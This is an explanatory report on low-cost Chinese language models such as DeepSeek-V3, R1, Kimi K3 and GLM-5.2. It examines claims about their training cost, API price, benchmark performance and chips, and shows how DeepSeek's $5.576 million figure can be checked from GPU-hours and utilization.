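# Low-cost Chinese AI models: how reliable are the claims about their performance and cost?

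## What are the low-cost Chinese models, and what has been claimed for them?

Low-cost Chinese AI models are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, that companies in China have released since late 2024. Their developers report results close to those of the best American models, and a training cost or price far below American levels. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which its developer said cost under $6 million to train. In January 2025 and again in July 2026, a Chinese release set off or deepened a fall in chip shares, as investors questioned whether AI would need as many expensive processors as they had assumed. The claims also matter to the US government, which restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A strong model trained cheaply on weaker chips would suggest that the restrictions achieve less than their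 designers hoped.

Five companies make most of the models in dispute:

- DeepSeek, which the head of a Chinese quantitative trading fund founded, makes the V series of general models and the reasoning model R1.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with backing from Alibaba, makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family.
- Z.ai, the international brand of the Beijing company Zhipu, makes the GLM models.
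- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes text models as well as video and speech generators.

### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it uses in this computation. A Moonshot representative quoted in *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026) compared parameters to neural connections in the brain and said that more of them can raise the upper limit of a model's capability.

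Developers set the parameters in two phases. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the predictions more accurate. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into a usable assistant. The developers train it on example answers, then have it attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Reasoning models such as R1 get a great deal of this reinforcement and write out long intermediate working before they answer. Post-training took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, but its share is no longer negligible for every developer. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from its earlier Kimi K3 by using substantially more computation on post-training, according to the company's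 Kimi site.

Many of these models share a design called mixture of experts. The network contains many parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token, so only a small part of the parameters is used at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, called the active parameters, for any one token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to Moonshot's Kimi site. The amount of arithmetic per token depends mainly on the active parameters, which makes such a model cheap to train and run for its size. All the parameters still have to be held in memory, so running a large model takes a lot of hardware.

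Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and the largest runs take well over 10²⁴. People calculating costs prefer the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips provides 49,152 GPU-hours a day, so the 2.664 million GPU-hours of V3's pre-training equal about 54 days on the cluster.

Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Most business customers buy it through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the developer's servers. They pay an API price per million tokens, with separate rates for the text they send and the text they receive. The seller's own cost may be higher or lower than this price.

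An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. One example is Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which can be downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers and journalists often call such models "open source", although the training data usually stays private. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one ranking, its Intelligence Index, and much of the press coverage relies on it.

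### Releases since December 2024

- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek released V3, with open weights and a technical report that included the cost figure.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model meant to compete with OpenAI's o1.
- November 2025: Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek released a preview of V4. The finished V4-Pro followed on 13 August.
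- June 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*.
- 17 July 2026: Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised the weights by 27 July.
- 23 October 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and by 4 November it had put the weights online.

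Updates now arrive every few weeks. In August, Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, a version for coding, long tasks and cybersecurity (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). In October, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, promising "faster task completion, and shorter outputs" (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026). The latest of these updates is Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which can also interpret images and is available through a subscription for programmers (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 23 November 2026).

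### The market falls of January 2025 and July 2026

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, shares in the American chip designer Nvidia fell 17 percent. According to figures published in The Edge Singapore, the fall erased $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history and more than double the previous record. The timing is a little odd if investors were reacting to the low training cost, because DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier, with V3. R1 probably made the figure matter because investors could now associate it with a model of the same type as OpenAI's newest.

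The July 2026 fall is harder to attribute to one model. Kimi K3 came out on a Friday, before American markets opened. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) reports that by the close Nvidia had lost 2.21 percent and the Nasdaq index 1.4 percent, and an index of semiconductor shares stood 20 percent below its recent peak. A market report in The Edge Singapore named K3 as the trigger for the selling of chip shares. Choe (2026), in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, wrote more cautiously that the news "further shook" markets in which chip shares had been under pressure for weeks. Choe also pointed to disappointing company results and to oil prices, which were climbing because of the war with Iran. On the same day, share indexes fell 6.5 percent in Taipei, 4 percent in Tokyo and 3 percent in Shanghai.

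The weekly figures support Choe's reading. Chip shares lost about 10 percent over the week, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal explainer. They were down 3.9 percent on the Friday morning and recovered part of that in the afternoon, so most of the week's loss seems to have come before Moonshot announced anything. The effect on privately held companies may have been larger, but it is only an estimate. Tony Sycamore, a market analyst at the broker IG, put the reduction in valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic at $314 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

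### Four claims that the press often merges

Coverage of these releases tends to mix four claims: the model was cheap to train, it is cheap to use, it performs as well as the best American models, and its developer achieved all this with restricted or Chinese-made chips. In January 2025 Windows Central reported the claim that R1 offered "superior performance to OpenAI's technology at just 3% of the cost". It is unclear from this whether the 3 percent refers to building the model or using it.

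Any of the four claims can be true while the others are false. A company can spend heavily on training and then sell access at a loss. A model can be cheap to run because it is small and somewhat weaker. A developer limited to restricted chips may well pay more for the same training run, since it needs more chips or more engineering work.

#### Training was cheap

This claim comes from the V3 technical report. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. DeepSeek warned in the same paragraph that the sum covers "only the official training" and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure is therefore the final-run cost, which is the price of the chip time used in the training run that produced the released model. It is not the total development cost, which is everything spent to get to the model, including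 experiments, failed runs, staff, data and chips.

Much of the press dropped the qualification. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, wrote that R1, by DeepSeek's own account, had taken two months and less than $6 million to build, and put this at 3 to 5 percent of the reported cost of creating o1. But the $5.576 million figure is for V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. The percentage also compares the cost of V3's final training run with the reported cost of creating o1, which may include much more than a final run. McKenna's article includes a correction further down from the hedge fund manager Gavin Baker, who called the $6 million price tag for R1 wildly misleading. He said a run at that price is possible if a lab "has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on prior research".

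Later developers have said less about money. Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times better "scaling efficiency" than its own Kimi K2. The claim concerns how well the design converts computation into capability and includes no price. Z.ai has not disclosed what it spent on GLM-5.2, according to AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Headlines still compared both releases to the "DeepSeek moment," and readers who remembered the $6 million figure could easily assume that these models had cost a similar amount.

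#### Use is cheap

In its V3 announcement, DeepSeek set the API price from February 2025 at $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, and called this "the best value in the market". Input that the servers had recently processed and could reuse cost $0.07 per million tokens. For R1, DeepSeek (2025) published prices about twice as high, at $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output. Baker estimated that R1 cost 93 percent less to use than o1, and thought this far more important than the training figure.

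Claims about the cost of using a model are separate from claims about the cost of training it, as GLM-5.2 shows. AsiaOne reported that the model costs roughly a sixth as much to operate as closed American models such as Claude and the GPT series. The same article found no disclosed development cost, so nobody outside Z.ai knew whether the model had also been cheap to make. Even for users, a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low total cost, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job.

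#### Performance matches the American frontier

"Frontier" in this debate means the most capable models available at a given time. When DeepSeek released R1, it described the model's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" in mathematics, code and reasoning tasks. Windows Central went further and described R1 as better than o1. DeepSeek had been more measured in its earlier report on V3. It called V3 "comparable to leading closed-source models", but said it was behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on factual questions in English, and slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software engineering.

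The gap between what the developer claimed and what the press reported was wider for Kimi K3. Moonshot's launch post said that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", which it named as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) similarly described K3's performance as "approaching" that of Fable. But the ChinaTechNews.com article attributed to Moonshot the claim that K3 rivals top-tier OpenAI and Anthropic models "at a fraction of the cost". Four days after the launch, Liu's *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (2026) described a concern in Silicon Valley that China had cut its lag to "weeks rather than months". The ranking in Moonshot's launch post is not enough evidence to estimate that lag in weeks or months.

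American officials have also overstated the models' performance, or at least invited others to. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". That comparison excluded Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which the US government had taken off the market. On the same podcast, Sacks placed GLM-5.2 "just a tick below" Opus 4.8, a lesser Anthropic model. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, predicted that month that the company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027, which implies that it had not yet done so.

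Moonshot made bolder claims for Kimi K3.1 Pro than before, saying that it "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". Its main evidence is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, on which it reports 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro, 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. This time an outside ranking was consistent with the claim. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the model had also passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's launch post also cites a rise from 55.95 percent for K3 to 61.2 percent for K3.1 Pro on the company's own coding benchmark, which is weaker evidence because Moonshot designed both the benchmark and the model.

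#### It was done on restricted or domestic chips

DeepSeek said in its V3 report that it trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a reduced version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. That claim covered one training run, but McKenna's article extended it to everything the company owned, saying that DeepSeek "only had access to" H800s and some older A100s. Sceptics attacked this broader claim, which is much harder to defend. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. Even if Wang was right, DeepSeek could still have trained V3 on H800s as it described.

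Commentators drew conclusions about chip restrictions from Kimi K3 without a claim from Moonshot about which chips trained it. The ChinaTechNews.com article presented the launch as a challenge to the view that the restrictions would hold China back, while acknowledging that it "remains unclear what chips Moonshot used". On the Monday after the launch, investors bid up Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, the country's largest contract manufacturer, which rose as much as 5.4 percent. Moonshot's launch post mentions Nvidia's H200 and a processor from an unnamed "alternative vendor", but as the hardware for a programming test that K3 took after it had been built, so neither mention identifies the chips that trained it.

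## What does DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure count, and what does it leave out?

The $5.576 million figure covers only the chip time for V3's final training run. DeepSeek has not published its total development cost, but two of its Chinese competitors have published part of theirs. By one estimate, final runs took about an eighth of one company's spending on research computing and just under a quarter of the other's. If DeepSeek divided its spending similarly, the computing behind V3 cost tens of millions of dollars.

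### The cost table in the V3 report

DeepSeek divides the training run into three stages and prices every GPU-hour at $2.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training accounts for almost 96 percent of the total. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took the 2.664 million hours in the first row. Context extension is further training on longer texts to prepare the model for long documents.

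The $2 rate is DeepSeek's assumption about the market rent, and the company may never have paid it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. A rental price is still a sensible way to value chip time, because rent has to cover the chip's purchase price, electricity and housing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed rates between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour for other Chinese training runs. At those rates V3's run would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, so the exact rate makes a limited difference.

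DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million from only the number of GPU-hours and a rental price for each hour. DeepSeek cautions that the total excludes earlier research and experiments, but it doesn't mention that wages, data purchases and idle chips are also left out.

DeepSeek could keep post-training to 5,000 GPU-hours partly because V3 learned from the outputs of an early reasoning model in the R1 series. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that V3's total does not include the cost of that reasoning model. R1 in turn builds on V3, so the published cost of each model leaves out work that DeepSeek did for the other.

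### The figures for R1, MiniMax-M1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025, but added one to the version of its paper that *Nature* published later that year. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the training at 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek used 101,000 of those hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned by reinforcement learning without first being shown example answers. It used another 5,000 to create examples for R1 to imitate, and 41,000 to train R1 itself.

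R1's training started from V3's base model, so $294,000 is the cost of turning V3 into R1. Adding V3's $5.6 million gives about $5.9 million for R1's final training from start to finish. McKenna reported less than $6 million for R1, so attaching V3's cost to R1 by mistake barely changed the amount. The company also used older A100 chips to prepare experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, but the cost table has no entry for that work, so the $294,000 leaves it out.

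The figure for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from June 2025, covers even less of the work. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports a rental cost of $534,700 for three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s, again about $2 per GPU-hour. MiniMax states clearly that this is the cost of the reinforcement learning. Before that, the company pre-trained an existing model, MiniMax-Text-01, on a further 7.5 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on example answers. The paper gives no price for any of this earlier work.

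The computation needed for pre-training is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters, so its extra pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens required about 63 percent as much computation as V3's whole pre-training. At V3's cost per operation, that would have cost more than $3 million, about six times the published figure for M1. This estimate excludes the original training of MiniMax-Text-01.

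The $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking is the least reliable of these figures, because Moonshot never published it. It comes from one unnamed source cited by CNBC, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. Moonshot did not comment at first, according to The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025), but the number still added to the model's popularity. Answering questions on Reddit a few days after the model's release, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that the $4.6 million "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments", according to Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*.

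Yang did not say the number was wrong or offer another. It is also unclear which model the number describes. The Decoder applied it to Kimi K2, while Lv applied it to K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2. If it covers only the added reasoning training, it leaves out the cost of the base model, as R1's $294,000 does. If it also covers K2's pre-training, its scope is closer to that of V3's $5.576 million. Outsiders cannot tell which it covers without a GPU-hour count.

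### Costs outside the final run

Experiments are probably the largest computing cost that the V3 figure leaves out. Before committing their best cluster to a design for two months, developers train many small models and extrapolate from the results how the full-size model will behave. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert describes thousands of such runs as common practice, mostly on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and estimates that V3's pre-training experiments took two to four times the reported total computing. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to between $11 million and $22 million. Lambert does this kind of work, but he had no inside information about DeepSeek, so his range is an educated guess. A table like DeepSeek's would also include only the final post-training run. Lambert says his team at the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for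 one called Tülu 3.

Failed runs could add to the cost. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return V3's final run to an earlier saved state, so failures within that run probably cost little. The company has not said how many larger runs it abandoned beforehand.

Research also carries over from one model to the next, which makes the total development cost of a single model hard to define. Patel and colleagues write that a whole team took several months to develop multi-head latent attention, a technique that greatly reduces the memory a model needs for long conversations. DeepSeek used it in V2, released in May 2024, and kept it for V3 and R1. V3's total therefore depends on whether one charges the work entirely to V2 or spreads it over all three models. A company's yearly spending avoids this problem, although it includes work on models that are never released.

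Staff costs are easier to bound. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and Interconnects estimates that a team of that size could easily cost more than $10 million a year. Even this low estimate is nearly twice the reported cost of V3's final run. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees and wrote that DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. If many employees earn close to that, the wage bill is several times higher than $10 million. 黄 (2026) reports in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, that the team has since grown to about 300 and that one group recently advertised about 150 more positions.

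Less is public about the cost of data than about any other item. The R1 cost table has an entry for creating fine-tuning data, but it counts only chip time. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples and had human annotators check some of the reasoning, but the $294,000 doesn't include their pay. MiniMax rebuilt its tools for extracting text from web pages and PDFs before M1's extra pre-training, and it didn't give a cost either. US agencies allege that DeepSeek's figure also omits the cost of data distilled from American models.

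### SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's hardware

The largest estimate in this debate comes from SemiAnalysis. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and $944 million to operate. They worked from a chip count, believing that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were apparently H20s, a version that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. High-Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek emerged, had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021.

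The result depends heavily on this count. Dividing $1.6 billion by 50,000 gives $32,000 per chip, close to the $30,000 market price that Interconnects uses for an H100. If DeepSeek has half as many chips, the server cost is probably about half as large. The public part of the SemiAnalysis article cites no documents or named sources for the count, and the firm sells its detailed model to clients. The article also gives no period for the $944 million, so readers cannot convert it to a yearly cost.

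Even if the $1.6 billion estimate is right, it is the value of a whole stock of equipment, and V3's training run used about 4 percent of those chips for two months. DeepSeek and High-Flyer share the chips and also use them for trading, research and serving customers. Most of the chips remained available for later models. Charging the entire $1.6 billion to V3 would therefore greatly overstate the model's cost. Adding it to the $5.576 million would also be wrong, because the $2 rent used to calculate that figure already includes a share of the chips' purchase price.

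Patel and colleagues avoid both mistakes. They use their totals to argue that the $6 million figure covers only one of many costs, and the other evidence supports them. Their argument about R1 was weaker. The original R1 paper did not mention computing, and they argued that DeepSeek had left out the amount because it would reveal more chips than the company's public story suggested. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used 512 H800s, a quarter as many as in the cluster that trained V3, for less than 12 days. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about $1 million for R1's added training was closer. The disclosed figure covers only the successful runs, so DeepSeek may have used many more chips for experiments, but training R1 itself did not require a large hidden stock.

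### What company accounts show

Some of DeepSeek's finances have since reached the press, though none of the figures below comes from audited accounts. In August 2026, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cited two people with knowledge of the company's financial data. A Chinese summary of that reporting, 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, adds that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. This covers server rental and purchases of chips and other computing equipment. The net loss was 935 million yuan in 2025 and 715 million in the seven months, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek’s first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*.

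DeepSeek's reported figures for 2025 are lower than the American estimates suggest. Interconnects estimated that running DeepSeek for a year would cost closer to $500 million. The reported loss and revenue for 2025 imply total expenses of only about $136 million, although some equipment purchases would not appear as expenses until later years. SemiAnalysis's operating cost of $944 million also looks high. Spread over four years, it is $236 million a year, more than DeepSeek's entire reported infrastructure spending in 2025. Either estimate could still be right, because High-Flyer may have paid for many of the shared chips and may still pay part of their running costs. The reports don't cover 2024, when DeepSeek trained V3, but they make a budget in the low hundreds of millions of dollars more likely for that period than one near a billion.

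DeepSeek is spending far more in 2026, and V3's successors come from a company with a budget of billions. In seven months it spent about as much on infrastructure as SemiAnalysis estimated all its servers had cost by January 2025. 黄 argues that making one R1 is different from running a frontier AI company for years, because reinforcement learning, testing and serving a growing number of users all require computing power between releases.

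Z.ai and MiniMax provide better evidence, because both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. In 2025 Z.ai lost 4.72 billion yuan ($683 million), more than six times its revenue of 724 million yuan. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes the growing loss mainly to research and development. A net loss includes many things besides training, so it is a poor measure of what any one model cost.

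The documents from the two listings also give a more useful number, each company's spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared this with the cost of the final training runs. For each released model, they found or estimated the number of arithmetic operations used in training, then converted it into dollars using assumptions about chip rent and the share of a chip's peak speed that developers achieve in practice. Because companies spend the money some months before a model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with models released one quarter later.

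| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI's row comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, because the company had not published such accounts. Epoch AI estimated that about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, and that the other $4.5 billion or so went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and similar work.

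The Chinese shares are also uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, but this is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Z.ai's 12.3 percent is probably too high, since its $216 million covers only fees to outside computing suppliers, not the company's own hardware. Under all of these estimates, most of the money went to something other than the final training runs.

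Denain and Wu also used the shares to test a common explanation for low Chinese costs, which is that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. If so, these companies should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With three companies and wide margins of error, the comparison cannot show whether imitation saves much research.

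If the shares for Z.ai and MiniMax also applied to DeepSeek, V3's $5.576 million would correspond to between $25 million and $45 million of research computing. OpenAI's share would give $58 million. Lambert's guess about experiments gives a somewhat lower range, $17 million to $28 million including the final run. Neither method is precise, and the shares may not suit a single model because they cover all of a company's models. But by both methods, the computing for V3 cost several times the published figure, probably tens of millions of dollars. Wages and data would add to this.

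DeepSeek may soon publish accounts that show some of the spending the $5.6 million figure leaves out. In July 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to list on a mainland Chinese exchange. It planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December and file shortly before or after the new year, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. By September it had chosen the bank CITIC Securities to lead a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, 黄 reported. Mainland prospectuses normally contain three years of accounts, so one filed in early 2027 could include DeepSeek's research spending in 2024.

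### Which comparisons are fair?

The best American comparison for V3 is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta reports that Llama's final training run took 30.84 million GPU-hours, while V3's took 2.788 million, about one eleventh as many. V3's H800 chips have the same computing power as the H100s that Meta used but exchange data more slowly. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's run would have cost $61.7 million.

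This elevenfold difference is real, and DeepSeek's model also performed better. Much of the difference probably comes from the models' designs. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, about one-eleventh as many. The two ratios match so closely partly by coincidence, because the companies also differed in numerical precision and in how fully they used their chips.

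Comparing V3 with Llama may also overstate V3's cost advantage, because other American models were cheaper to train than Llama. Patel and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train. They add that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions if that had been its total cost. A final run that cost, say, $30 million would be about five times as expensive as V3's.

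OpenAI's yearly spending on research computing, $5 billion, was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's. The periods differ by several months, and OpenAI was working on stronger models, so these ratios do not measure efficiency. But they do show, without relying on the $5.576 million figure, that some Chinese companies build competitive models on far smaller budgets.

Comparing the cost of a final training run with a company's total budget is misleading. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion by V3's $5.576 million gives a ratio of about 900, but almost all of that gap comes from counting different things. OpenAI's figure covers a year of experiments and several models, while DeepSeek's covers two months on one cluster. This kind of mismatch can produce a large gap even within one company. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, about 264 times the $534,700 cost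 it published for M1.

Academic papers have repeated the V3 figure in comparisons with American models without checking that the figures cover the same costs. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, compares V3's $5.6 million with an estimate of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and calls V3 significantly more cost-efficient. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same comparison with GPT-4o, which it puts at about $100 million. Neither passage explains whether the American figure covers only a final training run or a whole development programme, so readers can't tell whether the resulting ratios of roughly 10 to 20 are about right or several times too high.

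The final-run cost indicates what it would cost to train the same model again. Interconnects points out that the $5.5 million would be true at face value if DeepSeek had released its full training data and code with the model. Another company could then repeat the run without repeating the research. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed report, which spare competitors some of the experiments, but they would still have to assemble the data and work out the missing details.

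## Can outsiders check a claimed training cost?

Outsiders can test a claimed training cost without repeating the training run, which for DeepSeek's V3 would cost millions of dollars. They estimate how much computation the model needed and compare it with how much the chips could have done in the reported hours. DeepSeek's figure for V3 passes this test comfortably. However, the test needs numbers that only the developer can supply, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have supplied fewer of them for their latest models.

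### Checking DeepSeek-V3

The check begins with the training compute. For every token of training text, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per active parameter: one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Researchers call the formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. It leaves out part of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, so the true total is somewhat higher. For V3 the result is:

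6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, or about 9.6 billion seconds of chip time. Dividing the compute by the seconds gives an average of 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. Utilization is this average as a share of the chip's peak speed. Epoch AI assumed a peak of 1,500 trillion operations per second and got about 23 percent. Chips fall short of their peak mainly because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

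The result depends on the chip's assumed peak speed. Nvidia sold the H800 as a plug-in card (PCIe) and in a faster version mounted on the server's board (SXM). Epoch AI assumed the card, but DeepSeek describes connecting its chips with NVLink, Nvidia's fast link within a server, which makes the SXM version more likely. Both versions work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used a mix of number formats.

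| Assumed chip and number format | Peak, trillion operations per second | V3's utilization |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, 8-bit (Epoch AI's assumption) | 1,500 | 23% |
| SXM, 8-bit | 2,000 | 17% |
| SXM, 16-bit | 1,000 | 34% |
| PCIe, 16-bit | 750 | 46% |

The 8-bit rows are probably closer to the truth, but none of these values would be a reason to reject DeepSeek's claim. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at almost the same speed per chip. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper on the role of computing power in AI progress, lists Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours alongside V3's total and mentions doubts about DeepSeek's numbers without testing them. Meta used roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, compared with 343 trillion for V3 on chips with the same computing power. Meta reached that speed with 16-bit arithmetic,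 so DeepSeek's speed is not surprising, since it could do much of the work in the faster 8-bit format.

A developer could make a run look cheaper by reporting too few GPU-hours, but that would raise the implied utilization. If DeepSeek had claimed 1.2 million hours, the utilization would have been 51 percent on Epoch AI's assumptions, which is hard to believe for a mixture-of-experts model. A claim of 600,000 hours, or $1.2 million, would have required slightly more than 100 percent, which is impossible. DeepSeek's actual claim is more than four times that figure. Epoch AI considered the reported hours high, if anything, and was puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

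Epoch AI attributed the low utilization to communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips, so most tokens had to travel to experts on other chips and back. Epoch AI estimated that sending every token to its eight experts in all 58 expert layers would move about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole run, which would take 11 days over the network between servers. The results also have to come back, and the second half of each training step requires similar traffic, so communication alone could take longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips were calculating and by keeping much of the traffic within servers. Because this kind of model requires so much communication, low utilization is more believable than high utilization.

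A second outside check reached a similar result. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which suggests 13.4 trillion tokens for a model of V3's size. Its formulas give 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reports. The predicted cost is only $2.9 million because the paper assumes a much lower price for computing than DeepSeek does. The token estimate is close to DeepSeek's figure partly by luck, since the rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. The agreement on GPU-hours is better evidence because the paper did not start from DeepSeek's measure of speed.

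### What the check cannot detect

The utilization would look normal if a developer understated the tokens and the hours by the same factor. For example, if DeepSeek had trained V3 on 30 trillion tokens for 5.4 million GPU-hours and halved both numbers in its report, the utilization would still be 23 percent, but pre-training would have cost about $11 million.

Understating the number of training tokens could make DeepSeek's V3 figure wrong by a factor of two or so, but it could hardly account for the whole difference from Llama. V3's pre-training would have needed about 170 trillion tokens to use as many GPU-hours as Llama's. That is about five times the 33 trillion that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports for V4-Pro, a much newer model.

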